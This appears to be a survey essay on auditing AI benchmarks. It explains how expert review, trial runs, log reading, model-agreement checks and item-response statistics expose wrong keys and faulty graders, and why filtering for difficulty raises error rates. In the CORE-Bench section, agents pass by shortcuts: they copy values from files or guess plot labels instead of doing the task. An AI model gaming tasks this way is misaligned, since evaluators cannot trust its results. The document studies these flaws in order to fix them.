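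The platform also had shared public leaderboards, which Waters and colleagues describe as light gamification that encouraged authors to keep improving their tasks. They do not report measuring this effect. A leaderboard might also encourage authors to make tasks harder without making them sounder. Waters and colleagues saw no sign of bad incentives, and thought most contributors were simply curious about how well models understood their fields.

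The paper doesn't report how many faults this process found, how many tasks the authors changed or dropped, or how models scored on the first drafts compared with the final versions. It is good evidence that such a loop is practical for 70 tasks, but it can't show how much the loop improved them.

Waters and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark had no full external audit. They suggest that the calls and revisions partly make up for this, as does the fact that almost all contributors had passed the vetting for earlier benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. That vetting offers limited reassurance, because a later audit reported major problems in that exam.

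In April 2026, the four models in the paper's evaluation passed 15, 13, four and three of the 70 tasks. Even if no two models passed the same task, at least 35 tasks had no pass from any model. Many failures came from a limit of ten turns per run, so they are little evidence of the tasks' quality. But the published runs provide no independent confirmation of the reference answers for tasks that no model passed, so confidence in those answers depends on each task's author and on whatever review took place.

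### Independent reviewers

Trial runs can't expose a mistake that the models share with the author. All three models now pass the invented task, so nothing in their records calls for a closer look. A second pharmacologist reads it and objects that a patient who swallows a tablet absorbs the drug gradually and perhaps incompletely. Immediately after the tenth dose, very little of that dose has reached the bloodstream. The author and the models had all used a textbook simplification that holds for injections. After round three the task reads:

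> A patient receives 100 mg of a drug by rapid injection into a vein every six hours. The drug's half-life is six hours. How much of the drug is in the body immediately after the tenth dose? Answer in milligrams, to the nearest whole number.

The reference answer is still 200, but now it follows from the instruction. Before this change, a more careful solver might have allowed for absorption and lost the point.

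When reviewers see the reference solution probably matters, since it is easy to follow a plausible solution and overlook its assumptions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of published physics benchmarks, guarded against the answer key's influence by requiring experts to outline their own approach to a problem before reading the reference solution, but each problem had only one reviewer. Liu and colleagues had two people review each task and submit their verdicts before seeing each other's. This guards against one reviewer influencing the other, but both could see the reference answer during their review.

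*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark about reading workbooks, has reviewers examine the input file, the request, the criteria and also the reasoning the task author expects. In the invented task, a line in that reasoning such as "assume the whole dose is in the blood at once" would have revealed the problem straight away.

A single reviewer can easily miss something that another would catch. Four computer scientists independently reviewed each of the 89 command-line tasks in *No More, No Less* (2026), answering five questions with yes, no or unsure. All four passed 29 tasks and all four flagged three, but they disagreed on whether to flag the other 57. For each of those 57, a randomly chosen reviewer working alone would have had between a one-in-four and a three-in-four chance of raising no objection, depending on the task. Reviewers wrote a comment with every objection, even when it was only a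 doubt. The lead author revised the flagged parts and sent them back to the reviewers who had objected, until they agreed that the problem was gone.

In *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), questions with short answers had at least one independent review. Open-ended research questions had at least two, because they are graded with rubrics, a newer and less precise method. If a writer and a reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. Experts in each field then went over the whole set in a final meta-review. Discarding disputed questions is a safe rule for answer keys, although it presumably also removes some sound questions on which experts differ.

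Independent review is more difficult when the right answer depends on the task author's own life. In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) present 169 tasks in which an AI agent helps a particular person with matters such as finances or childcare. They assume that only someone who has been through a task knows which result was right for them in the long run, so each task author must have completed the task several times and lived with the results for over a year. A second task writer can check that the facts are accurate and the request is realistic, but must largely trust the author's account of their own preferences.

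LifeVal has three rounds of human review. A second task writer reviews each task first, then a trained lead reviewer checks that it is difficult enough and that an agent could complete it with the information provided, and finally a third expert approves it. Alongside the human review, one model attempts the task and a second model sorts the failures into problems with the rubric, the prompt or context, the environment, or the model that attempted it. The second model also proposes corrections, and human reviewers decide whether to adopt them.

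### How many faults the rounds found

The published numbers measure different things, and most of them are not counts of faults.

| Benchmark | Review before release | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSITE-STEM, Waters and colleagues | Live model feedback, run reports, calls with authors | 70 tasks; no count of faults |
| FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues | One or two independent reviews, then a meta-review | Over 500 and over 200 questions cut to public sets of 100 and 60 |
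| LifeVal, Yang and colleagues | Three human rounds, with a model sorting failures | 169 tasks; no count of faults |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig, Stump and colleagues | Worked solutions, model replies, three audit stages | 16 possible issues flagged in one stage, leading to 12 revisions and three removals; four more answers corrected later |
| EvoCowork, Liu and colleagues | Two independent reviews of 96 of the 240 tasks | 84 passed, 10 flagged, two rejected |
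| SkillsBench, *SkillsBench* | Automated checks, maintainer review, a report with a verdict | 87 of 400 submissions accepted |

FrontierScience's cuts look like a rejection rate of at least 70%, but Wang and colleagues kept the remaining questions private to help detect whether the public ones leak into training data. Some of the 700 or more questions had also gone through the whole review. SkillsBench accepted 22% of submissions, but besides faulty tasks, it rejected tasks that were unrealistic or that didn't become much easier when the agent had extra written guidance. LifeVal's four categories separate faults in the task from failures of the model, so they are well suited to counting faulty tasks, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many failures fell into each category.

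Some faults in the Leipzig questions survived several rounds of checking. By the end of the workshop, two models had checked each question against the guidelines, five had attempted it, and the contributor had written out a solution. The other contributors could read the questions, the models' answers and the solutions, and their discussions led to further corrections, some major. A language model then reviewed every submission for typing errors, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning, and flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. After the organisers wrote to the contributors concerned, 12 questions were reworded, mostly in minor ways, and three were removed from the benchmark.

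Further runs with stronger models led contributors to correct four more answers in the key. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. In the fourth case, the model's disagreement with the key pointed to an error, although the model's answer was also wrong.

In the last audit stage, contributors rechecked every question that no model had solved. COMPOSITE-STEM's paper doesn't describe such a step. By September 2026, at least one model had reached the stored answer on 99 of the 100 Leipzig questions. Because the guidelines asked for answers that were hard to guess, this agreement is strong evidence that most of the keys are now correct. It is weaker evidence for the few questions that turned out to have only a handful of possible answers.

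In Liu and colleagues' review of EvoCowork, the two reviewers gave the same verdict on 92 of the 96 tasks, and a third person settled the other four. The reviewers flagged or rejected 12 tasks, of which seven had ambiguous instructions and five had reference answers that missed a stated requirement. All 12 were then revised and checked again.

The reviewers checked 96 of the 240 tasks. If the other 144 had faults at the same rate of one in eight, about 18 faulty tasks went into the release unrepaired. This is a rough estimate, because the sample had equal numbers of tasks from each level of difficulty, which over-represented the easiest and hardest tasks.

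The breakdown also reflects the questions on the review form, which covered whether the instruction was clear and whether the reference answer was correct and met the requirements. None of them concerned the grader. Only the test with empty folders revealed that 22 graders gave credit for no work, which a reviewer reading the tasks could easily have missed.

### Where time pressure shortens the loop

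Experts' time is usually the scarcest resource in these reviews. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study in 2025 of a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, attended its meetings and interviewed its members. Three developers drafted criteria for an LLM judge, teaching consultants corrected them, and the developers ran the judge. Work on a benchmark is divided in a similar way, although this team was evaluating a product, and one team can't represent the whole field.

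The developers first wrote criteria from online guides to good practice and found them too generic. One developer estimated that such criteria would score about six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine. Since the developers doubted that busy experts would do the work on their own, they organised three workshops of an hour and a half, each with two paid experts. The criteria took nine hours of expert time in total, compared with 40 hours or more of authors' time for each FrontierCode task.

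In the workshops, the experts edited the draft criteria and compared the chatbot's replies with the judge's scores. Where they disagreed with a score, they tried to clarify the criterion behind it. They couldn't rerun the judge during the session to see whether the new wording helped, so their edits stayed small. One expert asked for a way to change the wording and see how the rating changed. COMPOSITE-STEM offered something close to this.

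The experts spent some of their time working out the assignment. Several judged the chatbot, although the developers wanted them to judge the criteria. One said it took a while to understand what they were evaluating, and another would have liked to see the criteria beforehand, to connect them with practical experience. Sending the material in advance would take the developers almost no effort.

The team had also planned for experts to rate the chatbot's replies by reading each conversation in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score with a reason. This proved so tedious that the developers did the rating instead, confident that after the workshops they knew how an expert would judge. They could still catch obvious errors, but they had brought in experts because they lacked the knowledge to set the standard, and subtler mistakes in the content would be the hardest for them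 to see.

Larger projects save time by having senior experts check only a sample. For the 1,346 professional tasks in *Xpertbench* (2026), a second expert reviewed every rubric line by line and sent it back until no issues remained. Senior experts then examined about 30% of the tasks. Their checks can reveal problems common across the collection, but the author and the second expert have to catch any isolated fault in the other 70%.

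Teams also keep editing after the experts have finished. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts helped annotate 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria. Reviewers had to consider whether the inputs were sufficient, whether the task leaked the answer, and whether the rubric allowed for other valid solutions. The final benchmark has 406 tasks, 394 of which have expert feedback. The developers then adapted tasks and rubrics and selected criteria without another round of human review, so the experts' approval applies to earlier versions of some tasks.

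## Using trial runs to tell a model's failure from a task's fault

A failing grade on a trial run doesn't show whether the fault lies with the model, the task or both. One CORE-Bench task involves rerunning the code behind a published classifier and reporting how well it performs. In a run that Nadgir and colleagues examined, the links to the data led to a directory that didn't exist, so GPT-5.4 found an empty input folder. It searched the web for the published result and submitted one from the wrong experimental condition. The missing data was a fault in the environment, but Claude Opus 4.6 fixed broken links in the same task and passed, so the failure was partly GPT-5.4's.

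How often the task is at fault varies widely. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on problems with checkable answers, two people labeled the errors in 60 runs recorded as failures. Only 42 of those runs passed a screening for valid tasks and correctly recorded outcomes. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of models' basic reliability, a reviewer examined 248 wrong answers from human testers and attributed 244 to the testers' own mistakes and only four to the question or its key.

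### Checks that need no model

Some checks involve no model, so if one fails, the fault must be in the task. The two basic checks are that the reference solution passes and that an empty response fails. For an agent task, the developer applies the reference patch to a fresh copy of the environment and runs the hidden tests, then runs the same tests on a second, unmodified copy. If the reference solution fails, the solution, the grader or the environment is broken, and models' failures are not evidence about their ability until someone repairs the fault. If the empty response passes, every model's pass is in doubt.

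For short answers, it helps to submit the reference answer in several forms, which would have quickly exposed the GSM8K grader's faulty handling of dollar amounts. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the grader even rejected "$7.00" on a question that gives prices to two decimal places.

Both checks have to run again after every change to the task. Adding a stricter test can make the reference solution fail, and loosening a grader to accept more formats can let an empty response pass. New software versions count as changes too. In one CORE-Bench task, the value read off a curve depends on whether the script runs under Python 3.6, as in the original study, or under Python 3.12 with newer libraries. The reference solution therefore has to run in the same environment as the agents.

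It also has to run more than a few times if the result might vary. Three runs weren't enough to catch the CORE-Bench task with the unstable answer. If a script gives its usual answer 80% of the time, three runs will all give that answer about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and ten runs will all give it only 11% of the time.

Repeating the reference solution, even many times, tests only one route to the answer. Another CORE-Bench task is to report a p-value that depends on random sampling. The script sets the random seed in its opening lines, so every full run gives the same p-value. An agent that reruns only the relevant calculation gets a different one. The reference solution runs the whole script, so the fault stays hidden until someone solves the task another way.

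### What to look for in a trajectory

Nadgir and colleagues' June 2026 study gives the most explicit account of finding such faults by reading trajectories. They examined the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult version of the benchmark, in which the agent's only instructions for running a paper's code are in the authors' README file. They used Docent, a program in which a language model searches records of agents' runs for behaviour the user describes.

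For runs that the grader had failed, they checked whether the agent had solved the task from start to finish and given a defensible answer. For runs that the grader had passed, they checked whether the agent had skipped the reproduction or done the wrong final calculation. For all runs, they checked whether the agent could have found the answer without running the paper's code, either by reading a value already stored in the files or by trivial counting. People then read every failed run and every run that the software had flagged.

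The grade and the verdicts on the agent's process and final calculation together determine what happens to the task.

| Grade | Process | Calculation | Likely explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Correct | Correct | Fault in the question, key or grading | Edit the task |
| Fail | Correct | Incorrect | Agent's error | None |
| Fail | Incorrect | Either | Agent's error | None |
| Fail | Impossible | Impossible | Missing data or software | Remove the task |
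| Pass | Correct | Correct | Sound pass | None |
| Pass | Incorrect | Correct | Agent ran only the code it needed | None |
| Pass | Either | Incorrect | Guess, or a value copied from the files | Remove the task |

Fifteen tasks had errors. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer (the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest). Another kind of problem, shortcuts, affected 20 tasks. In one, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. In another, the agent could get the answer by counting the rows marked TRUE in a data file.

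Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so the problems affected 31 of the 45 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16, edited 15 and added 10 new ones, resulting in the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. Some of the edits let the grader accept more than one answer. For example, one question was about the colour of a line that appears in two plots in different colours.

Nadgir and colleagues argue that weaker agents could hardly have exposed these problems, because software conflicts stopped them too early. This is convincing for the grading errors but less so for some of the shortcuts, since an agent can count rows in a file without running the paper's code. A reviewer who had looked for answers left in the files might have found a few of these shortcuts when the benchmark was new.

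The revised benchmark seems much cleaner. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks with one scaffold, so none of them is impossible. Nadgir and colleagues also classified 56 failures on the new version by cause. Eighteen came from computing the wrong quantity and 17 from running out of time. Only three came from rounding or answer format, the failures most likely to be the grader's fault.

They warn, however, that reading logs does not catch every fault. Someone has to specify what to look for, some faults appear only in particular runs, and people have to check the language model's verdicts. For example, their companion benchmark, which covers other fields such as physics and engineering, began with 30 draft tasks. After reading the runs of three agents, they removed 12 tasks, edited eight and added six. Twelve further runs then exposed more errors, and they removed another five of the 24 tasks,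 or about one in five.

Language models seem able to help people read trial runs. When *AlphaDiana* compared a model's error labels with those of two people, on decisions where all three had the same evidence, the model agreed with the people 86.7% of the time and the people agreed with each other 85.0% of the time. LifeVal's developers used a model to sort failures by cause. The team that repaired SWE-Bench Pro also audited failed runs, and more recent systems automate most of this auditing.

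### When several models disagree with the key

Reading trajectories is slow, and for multiple-choice questions there may be little to read. A quicker method is to look for questions where several models give the same answer but it differs from the key. In such cases, either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied this method to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' answer was right in 61. In the other two, either no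 option was fully correct or experts preferred a third option.

One of the wrong keys was for a question about buying a Chinese-made entertainment system in the United States. According to the key, both net exports and GDP would fall. All 12 models correctly answered that GDP would stay the same. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and the purchase raises consumption by the price of the system and lowers net exports by the same amount.

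Even if the six unsettled keys are all correct, the method's precision was 91% (63 of 69). *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier expert review, had already found 34 of the 63 errors, so these have the best support. Some of the mistakes it found were as simple as a key that gives C where the original source gives B. The other 29 errors rest on Yue and Vance's own judgement of questions they had picked out because the models disagreed with the key.

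Recall was much lower, at 40%. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously contradicted only 34 of them. Requiring unanimity can miss many errors even when the models are accurate. If each model gave the true answer 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would do so on only 54% of questions (0.95¹²). A model may also have memorised a wrong key, since MMLU has been public for years. Lowering the threshold to, say, ten of the 12 models would find more errors but also flag more correct keys.

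### Shared mistakes

Agreement among 12 language models is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 people who studied separately, because the models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this overlap in mistakes with three models that answer questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the questions, which removes any connection between the models' mistakes, lowered the figure to 26–27%.

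A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong, and that two models both give the true answer to 85% of those questions. On the questions with correct keys, each model errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both err on 1% of these questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.27%. When the two models agree against the key, the chance that the key is wrong is then

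0.05 × 0.85 / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.0027) = 94%.

Now suppose the models tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both err on 5% of them and choose the same wrong option in 70% of those cases. The probability that both choose the same wrong option rises from 0.0027 to 0.035, and the chance that the key is wrong drops to 56%. The error rates are invented, but the shares of matching errors are close to the measured ones. The image study found that all usable answers agreed on something other than the key for 134 of a benchmark's 1,500 questions. It treats those questions only as candidates for review.

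Agreement is even less informative on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. The unanimous answer contradicted the key on between 13% and 22% of these questions in three standard benchmarks, and on 79% in MedXpertQA, an expert-level benchmark. It's hard to believe that so many of an expert exam's keys are wrong, so most of these contradictions must be mistakes shared by all eight answers.

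Another medical study, *From Small to Large* (2026), had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the answer keys of 612 questions that 12 models had answered. Claude had no information about how the models had done. It answered each question itself before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined each complaint, and the complaint stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

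| Result among the 12 models | Questions | Keys faulted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 right | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All 12 wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |

At least eight models chose the same answer on 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed. The audit faulted 59 of those 94 keys (63%), compared with six of the 13 where the models were more divided. Thirteen questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but failure by every model may have been a better sign of a faulty key than agreement on an answer. Reassuringly, the audit faulted none of the 60 keys for questions that every model solved, although with so small a sample the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The auditor is also a language model, so its verdicts may partly reflect a tendency to favor the same answers as the other twelve models.

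When a task has open-ended answers, the repetition of a rejected answer can be very weak evidence that the answer key should include it. *The Shared Word* (2026) covers Dutch puzzles in which the solver finds one word that fits three clues. Its annotators had already searched the rejected answers of some models and one person for valid alternatives to the key. They then checked 532 other rejected answers that had each come up at least six times, and found only three that should have been accepted. The earlier review had probably caught most of the valid alternatives, but the other 529 answers were still wrong despite being common.

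The annotators added this second check because they realised that the first was unfair. If reviewers examine only a few models' rejected answers and add the valid ones to the key, those models gain points, while others lose points for equally good answers that nobody checked. The same problem can arise when a developer repairs a benchmark using trial runs from only one or two models.

### Questions that strong models fail and weak models pass

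Simple agreement treats all models alike, but Truong and colleagues also use differences in the models' strength. They start from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its average score, which makes sense only if the questions all draw on roughly one underlying ability. If they do, a stronger model should be more likely than a weaker one to pass any given question.

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ passes question j with probability

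P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − zⱼ)),

where zⱼ is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%, and it rises with θ on every question. The Rasch model also assumes that once ability is fixed, passing one question doesn't affect the chance of passing another. Results on two questions can then be related only through ability. Since ability helps on both, their covariance can't be negative.

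Truong and colleagues turn this into three statistics. Let Xⱼ be 1 if a model passes question j and 0 if it fails, and let S be the model's total score. The item-total correlation compares results on one question with the totals:

rⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, S) / (σ(Xⱼ) × σ(S)),

where σ is the standard deviation across models. The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all other questions k and compares the sum with what chance would produce:

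Zⱼ = √(m − 1) × Σₖ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) / √(Σₖ Var(Xⱼ) × Var(Xₖ)),

where m is the number of models.

The third statistic is the average tetrachoric correlation. It is based on the assumption that each model has a hidden level of performance on each question, that these levels are continuous and normally distributed, and that a model passes when its level exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the hidden levels on two questions that would reproduce the observed counts of passes and fails. It has the same sign as ad − bc, where a is the number of models that pass both questions, d is the number that fail both, and b and c are the numbers that pass only the first and only the second. Under the Rasch model, none of the three statistics should be negative, apart from chance variation, so a low or negative value is a reason to inspect the question.

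The total S includes the question itself, which pushes the item-total correlation up a little. The item-rest correlation avoids this by using the score on all the other questions. For a pass-or-fail question it has a convenient form,

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ and M₀ are the average rest scores of the models that pass and fail the question, s is the standard deviation of the rest scores, and p is the share of models that pass.

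Here are invented results for ten models on a sound question and on one with a wrong key.

| Model | Score on the other questions | Sound question | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | Fail | Pass |
| B | 50 | Fail | Pass |
| C | 55 | Fail | Fail |
| D | 60 | Pass | Pass |
| E | 65 | Fail | Fail |
| F | 70 | Pass | Fail |
| G | 75 | Pass | Pass |
| H | 80 | Pass | Fail |
| I | 85 | Pass | Fail |
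| J | 90 | Pass | Fail |

The rest scores have a standard deviation of 14.4. On the sound question, the six models that pass average 76.7 and the four that fail average 53.8, so

r = (76.7 − 53.8) / 14.4 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.78.

On the question with the wrong key, the four models that pass average 57.5 and the six that fail average 74.2. The correlation is −0.57 because the models that pass are mostly weak ones that made the same mistake as the key's author.

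A question from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, shows how this can happen without a wrong answer key. It asks, in heavy slang, for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" and tech entrepreneur. "Bird" means a woman, and the question is meant to test whether models go along with a negative stereotype. Models that miss the slang and write about an actual bird score higher.

These statistics can't detect a question that every model fails, because its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Often, no model would pass a coding task like pylint-4551, whose function name can't be guessed, and only someone who reads the runs will see why. Questions that every model fails therefore need their own review.

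### How well the statistics work

Truong and colleagues first tested their method on 997 GSM8K questions with results from 90 models. An earlier review had judged 88 of the questions ambiguous or wrongly keyed. The three statistics found these faster than simpler measures of disagreement did, but each missed a different set. Using the statistics, an expert found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had overlooked.

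They then had people with relevant expertise review the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. For example, two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked a Thai exam. In that exam, text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so one question had no correct option. On the benchmark with the highest share of confirmed faults, the reviewers found that 84% of the flagged questions (42 of 50) were faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but the paper reports it as the maximum.

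Precision should also be compared with a baseline. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions are invalid, so 50 questions picked at random would include about 15 invalid ones. To find grading faults, Truong and colleagues suggest a first pass by a language model that sees the question, the key and several models' responses. On those first 100 questions, 98% of its warnings were correct.

The statistics rely on the models' original scores to tell strong models from weak ones, but those scores can be wrong. DeepSeek-R1's jump from near the bottom of GSM8K to second place means that its original scores badly understated its ability. One misplaced model among 90 does little harm. But if a grader penalised a way of writing answers that many strong models shared, the rankings could be so distorted that faulty questions looked normal. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of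 Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, recommend repeated rounds of reviewing the most suspicious questions, fixing or removing the bad ones, and scoring the models again.

Hardy and colleagues also compared many such statistics by how often each ranks a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing would score 50%. The item-rest correlation scored 79% on high-school mathematics and 87% on both GSM8K and five MMLU subjects. Their new statistic measures how much of the variation in one question's results can be explained by a never-decreasing function of another question's results. It scored 91% on high-school mathematics, 87% on GSM8K and 86% on the MMLU subjects, a clear improvement only on high-school mathematics. A person still has to check whether the fault lies in the key, the wording or the grading, because none of these statistics shows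 which.

### When the assumption fails

If a benchmark measures several abilities, a perfectly sound question can have a negative correlation. Imagine a test made up mostly of science problems, with a few harmful requests that a model should refuse. If the models that are best at science happen to refuse less often, the refusal questions will look faulty. Truong and colleagues show that with several abilities, the covariance of two questions has approximately the sign of

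λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ,

where λⱼ lists how much each ability helps on question j and Σ describes how the abilities vary together across models. The result can't be negative if every ability helps or makes no difference, and the abilities tend to rise together. It can be negative if an ability that helps on one question hurts on another.

A correlation between total scores isn't enough to rule this out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found three pairs whose totals correlated fairly strongly, from 0.50 to 0.57, but where separate abilities predicted the results on individual questions better than a shared one. One pair was a bias test and a reasoning test. Hardy and colleagues suggest computing the statistics within topics when a benchmark is this varied.

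The greater obstacle before release is having too few models. With only ten, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.3 in either direction, enough to make many sound questions look bad. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from the same developer tend to behave alike. Running one model repeatedly makes its results more precise but doesn't increase the number of models.

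Such data exist for popular benchmarks after release. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* contains the results of 71 models on 13,868 MMLU questions. By contrast, the Leipzig mathematicians tried their draft questions on five models. COMPOSITE-STEM has 70 tasks and a limit of one hour per run, so testing 60 models once on a benchmark like it could take up to 4,200 hours of agent time. Every task that an author then revised would need 60 new runs.

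## How selecting for difficulty affects the share of wrong answer keys

Evaluation developers use trial runs to find both faulty tasks and difficult ones. Many keep only the tasks that current models fail, since a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to compare them. This conflicts with the aim of removing faulty tasks, because when an answer key is wrong, even an excellent model's correct answer is marked wrong. Filtering for difficulty therefore removes many sound questions but keeps nearly all those with wrong keys, which raises the share of wrong keys in the benchmark.

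Suppose that experts draft 10,000 questions and 5% of them have wrong keys. The models solve 80% of the sound questions. On questions with a wrong key, they happen to give the same wrong answer as the key 2% of the time. If the developer keeps only the failures, 1,900 of the 9,500 sound questions remain, along with 490 of the 500 wrong keys. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a kept question has a wrong key is

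0.05 × 0.98 / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.049 / 0.239,

or about 20%. The filter has added no errors, but the error rate is four times as high as before.

The result depends heavily on how good the models are. In the table, only their success rate on sound questions changes.

| Sound questions solved | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,600 | 490 | 6.1% |
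| 50% | 4,750 | 490 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 490 | 20.5% |
| 90% | 950 | 490 | 34.0% |
| 95% | 475 | 490 | 50.8% |
| 99% | 95 | 490 | 83.8% |

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong has little effect on the share of wrong answer keys when the models are weak, but when they are very strong, most of the remaining questions have wrong keys, even if the experts are as careful as ever. A team that reuses a procedure from a few years ago with today's models should expect a worse benchmark unless it also checks the keys more thoroughly.

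Changing the 2% has less effect. If the models matched a wrong key 30% of the time instead of 2%, as could happen on multiple-choice questions where they share the question writer's misconception, the share of wrong keys in the 80% row would fall only to about 16%. The calculation also assumes that experts make mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions. They probably make more on hard ones, which would raise the share.

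The same arithmetic applies to any fault that makes a grader reject correct work. But the developer throws out tasks with lax graders as too easy, because models pass them.

### Measurements on image benchmarks

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how selecting for difficulty affects the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with the object they show. Annotators have relabeled all 50,000 images in its validation set, so Guo could select the images that classifiers failed on and count how many had wrong labels. Across the whole set, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of these had wrong labels. A group of 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 images, and the labels were wrong on 61% of those that the annotators could settle. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of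 a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what selecting for difficulty is supposed to find.

Guo summarises the effect as

θ = πc / f,

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors, π is their share in the whole set, c is the fraction of wrongly labeled images that survive and f is the fraction of all images that survive. In the invented example, π is 5%, c is 98% and f is 23.9%. For the 66 classifiers, the formula implies that about 21% of the wrongly labeled images survived, compared with under 2% of the correctly labeled ones. A strict filter can therefore lose most of the wrong labels, since one of many models will often reproduce the mistake, and still end up with a much higher error rate.

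CIFAR-10, an easier image set on which some classifiers are almost perfect, resembles the bottom of the table. Only 0.8% of its labels are wrong, but the strictest filters built from Guo's most accurate classifiers left between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those were mislabeled.

The share of wrong answer keys varies more among published benchmarks built from models' failures. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers, although its developers had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier had misclassified, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who couldn't see any model's output judged 10% of ImageNet-A's labels wrong, about the same as in ordinary ImageNet. That estimate is rough, because the annotator found 60 of the 200 sampled images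 unclear.

AdVQA is a set of image questions that fooled models. Guo was surprised that its official answers were disputed less often than those of the ordinary comparison set (10.5% against 19.2%). Guo suggests this is because the developers had removed questions that annotators considered invalid. So a benchmark filtered for difficulty can still be sound, but the human check that follows the filter becomes much more important.

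### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark built this way. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gathered questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to everyone whose question was accepted.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to test each question on leading models of 2024 before submitting it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted every question, and two more OpenAI models attempted those without images. Every model that attempted an exact-match question had to get it wrong, but one model was allowed to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. If models reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors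 to change the question, for example by adding answer options.

The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If each attempt was a separate question, roughly 19% passed the filter. An error rate of 3% among the drafts would then become about 16% among the questions that reached the reviewers, by Guo's formula with c at 98%. The true figure is unknown, partly because contributors may have tested several versions of one question, but careful experts could easily get 3% of very difficult questions wrong.

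Human review had two stages. In the first, each question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the relevant field, who scored it from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and a group of reviewers who had done well in the first stage used the earlier comments to choose the best questions. According to Scale AI, the first public release had 3,000 questions. The benchmark now has 2,500, and the organisers keep another set private.

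Reviewers did not have to verify every answer. Their instructions were to check whether the answer was plausible, but they could skip this check if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. A whole review was expected to take three to five minutes. The scoring guides mostly covered difficulty, scope and format.

Five minutes is too short to solve most graduate-level questions, so the review was weakest at catching wrong answer keys, the fault that the filter had made more common. The organisers had a practical reason for the limit, since solving all 13,000 questions at one hour each would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. Contributors also had to supply a detailed solution, which reviewers could check.

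### The dispute over its errors

The organisers knew that errors remained, so after the first release they opened a public review with rewards for reporting serious mistakes. They checked each report themselves, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also hired students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

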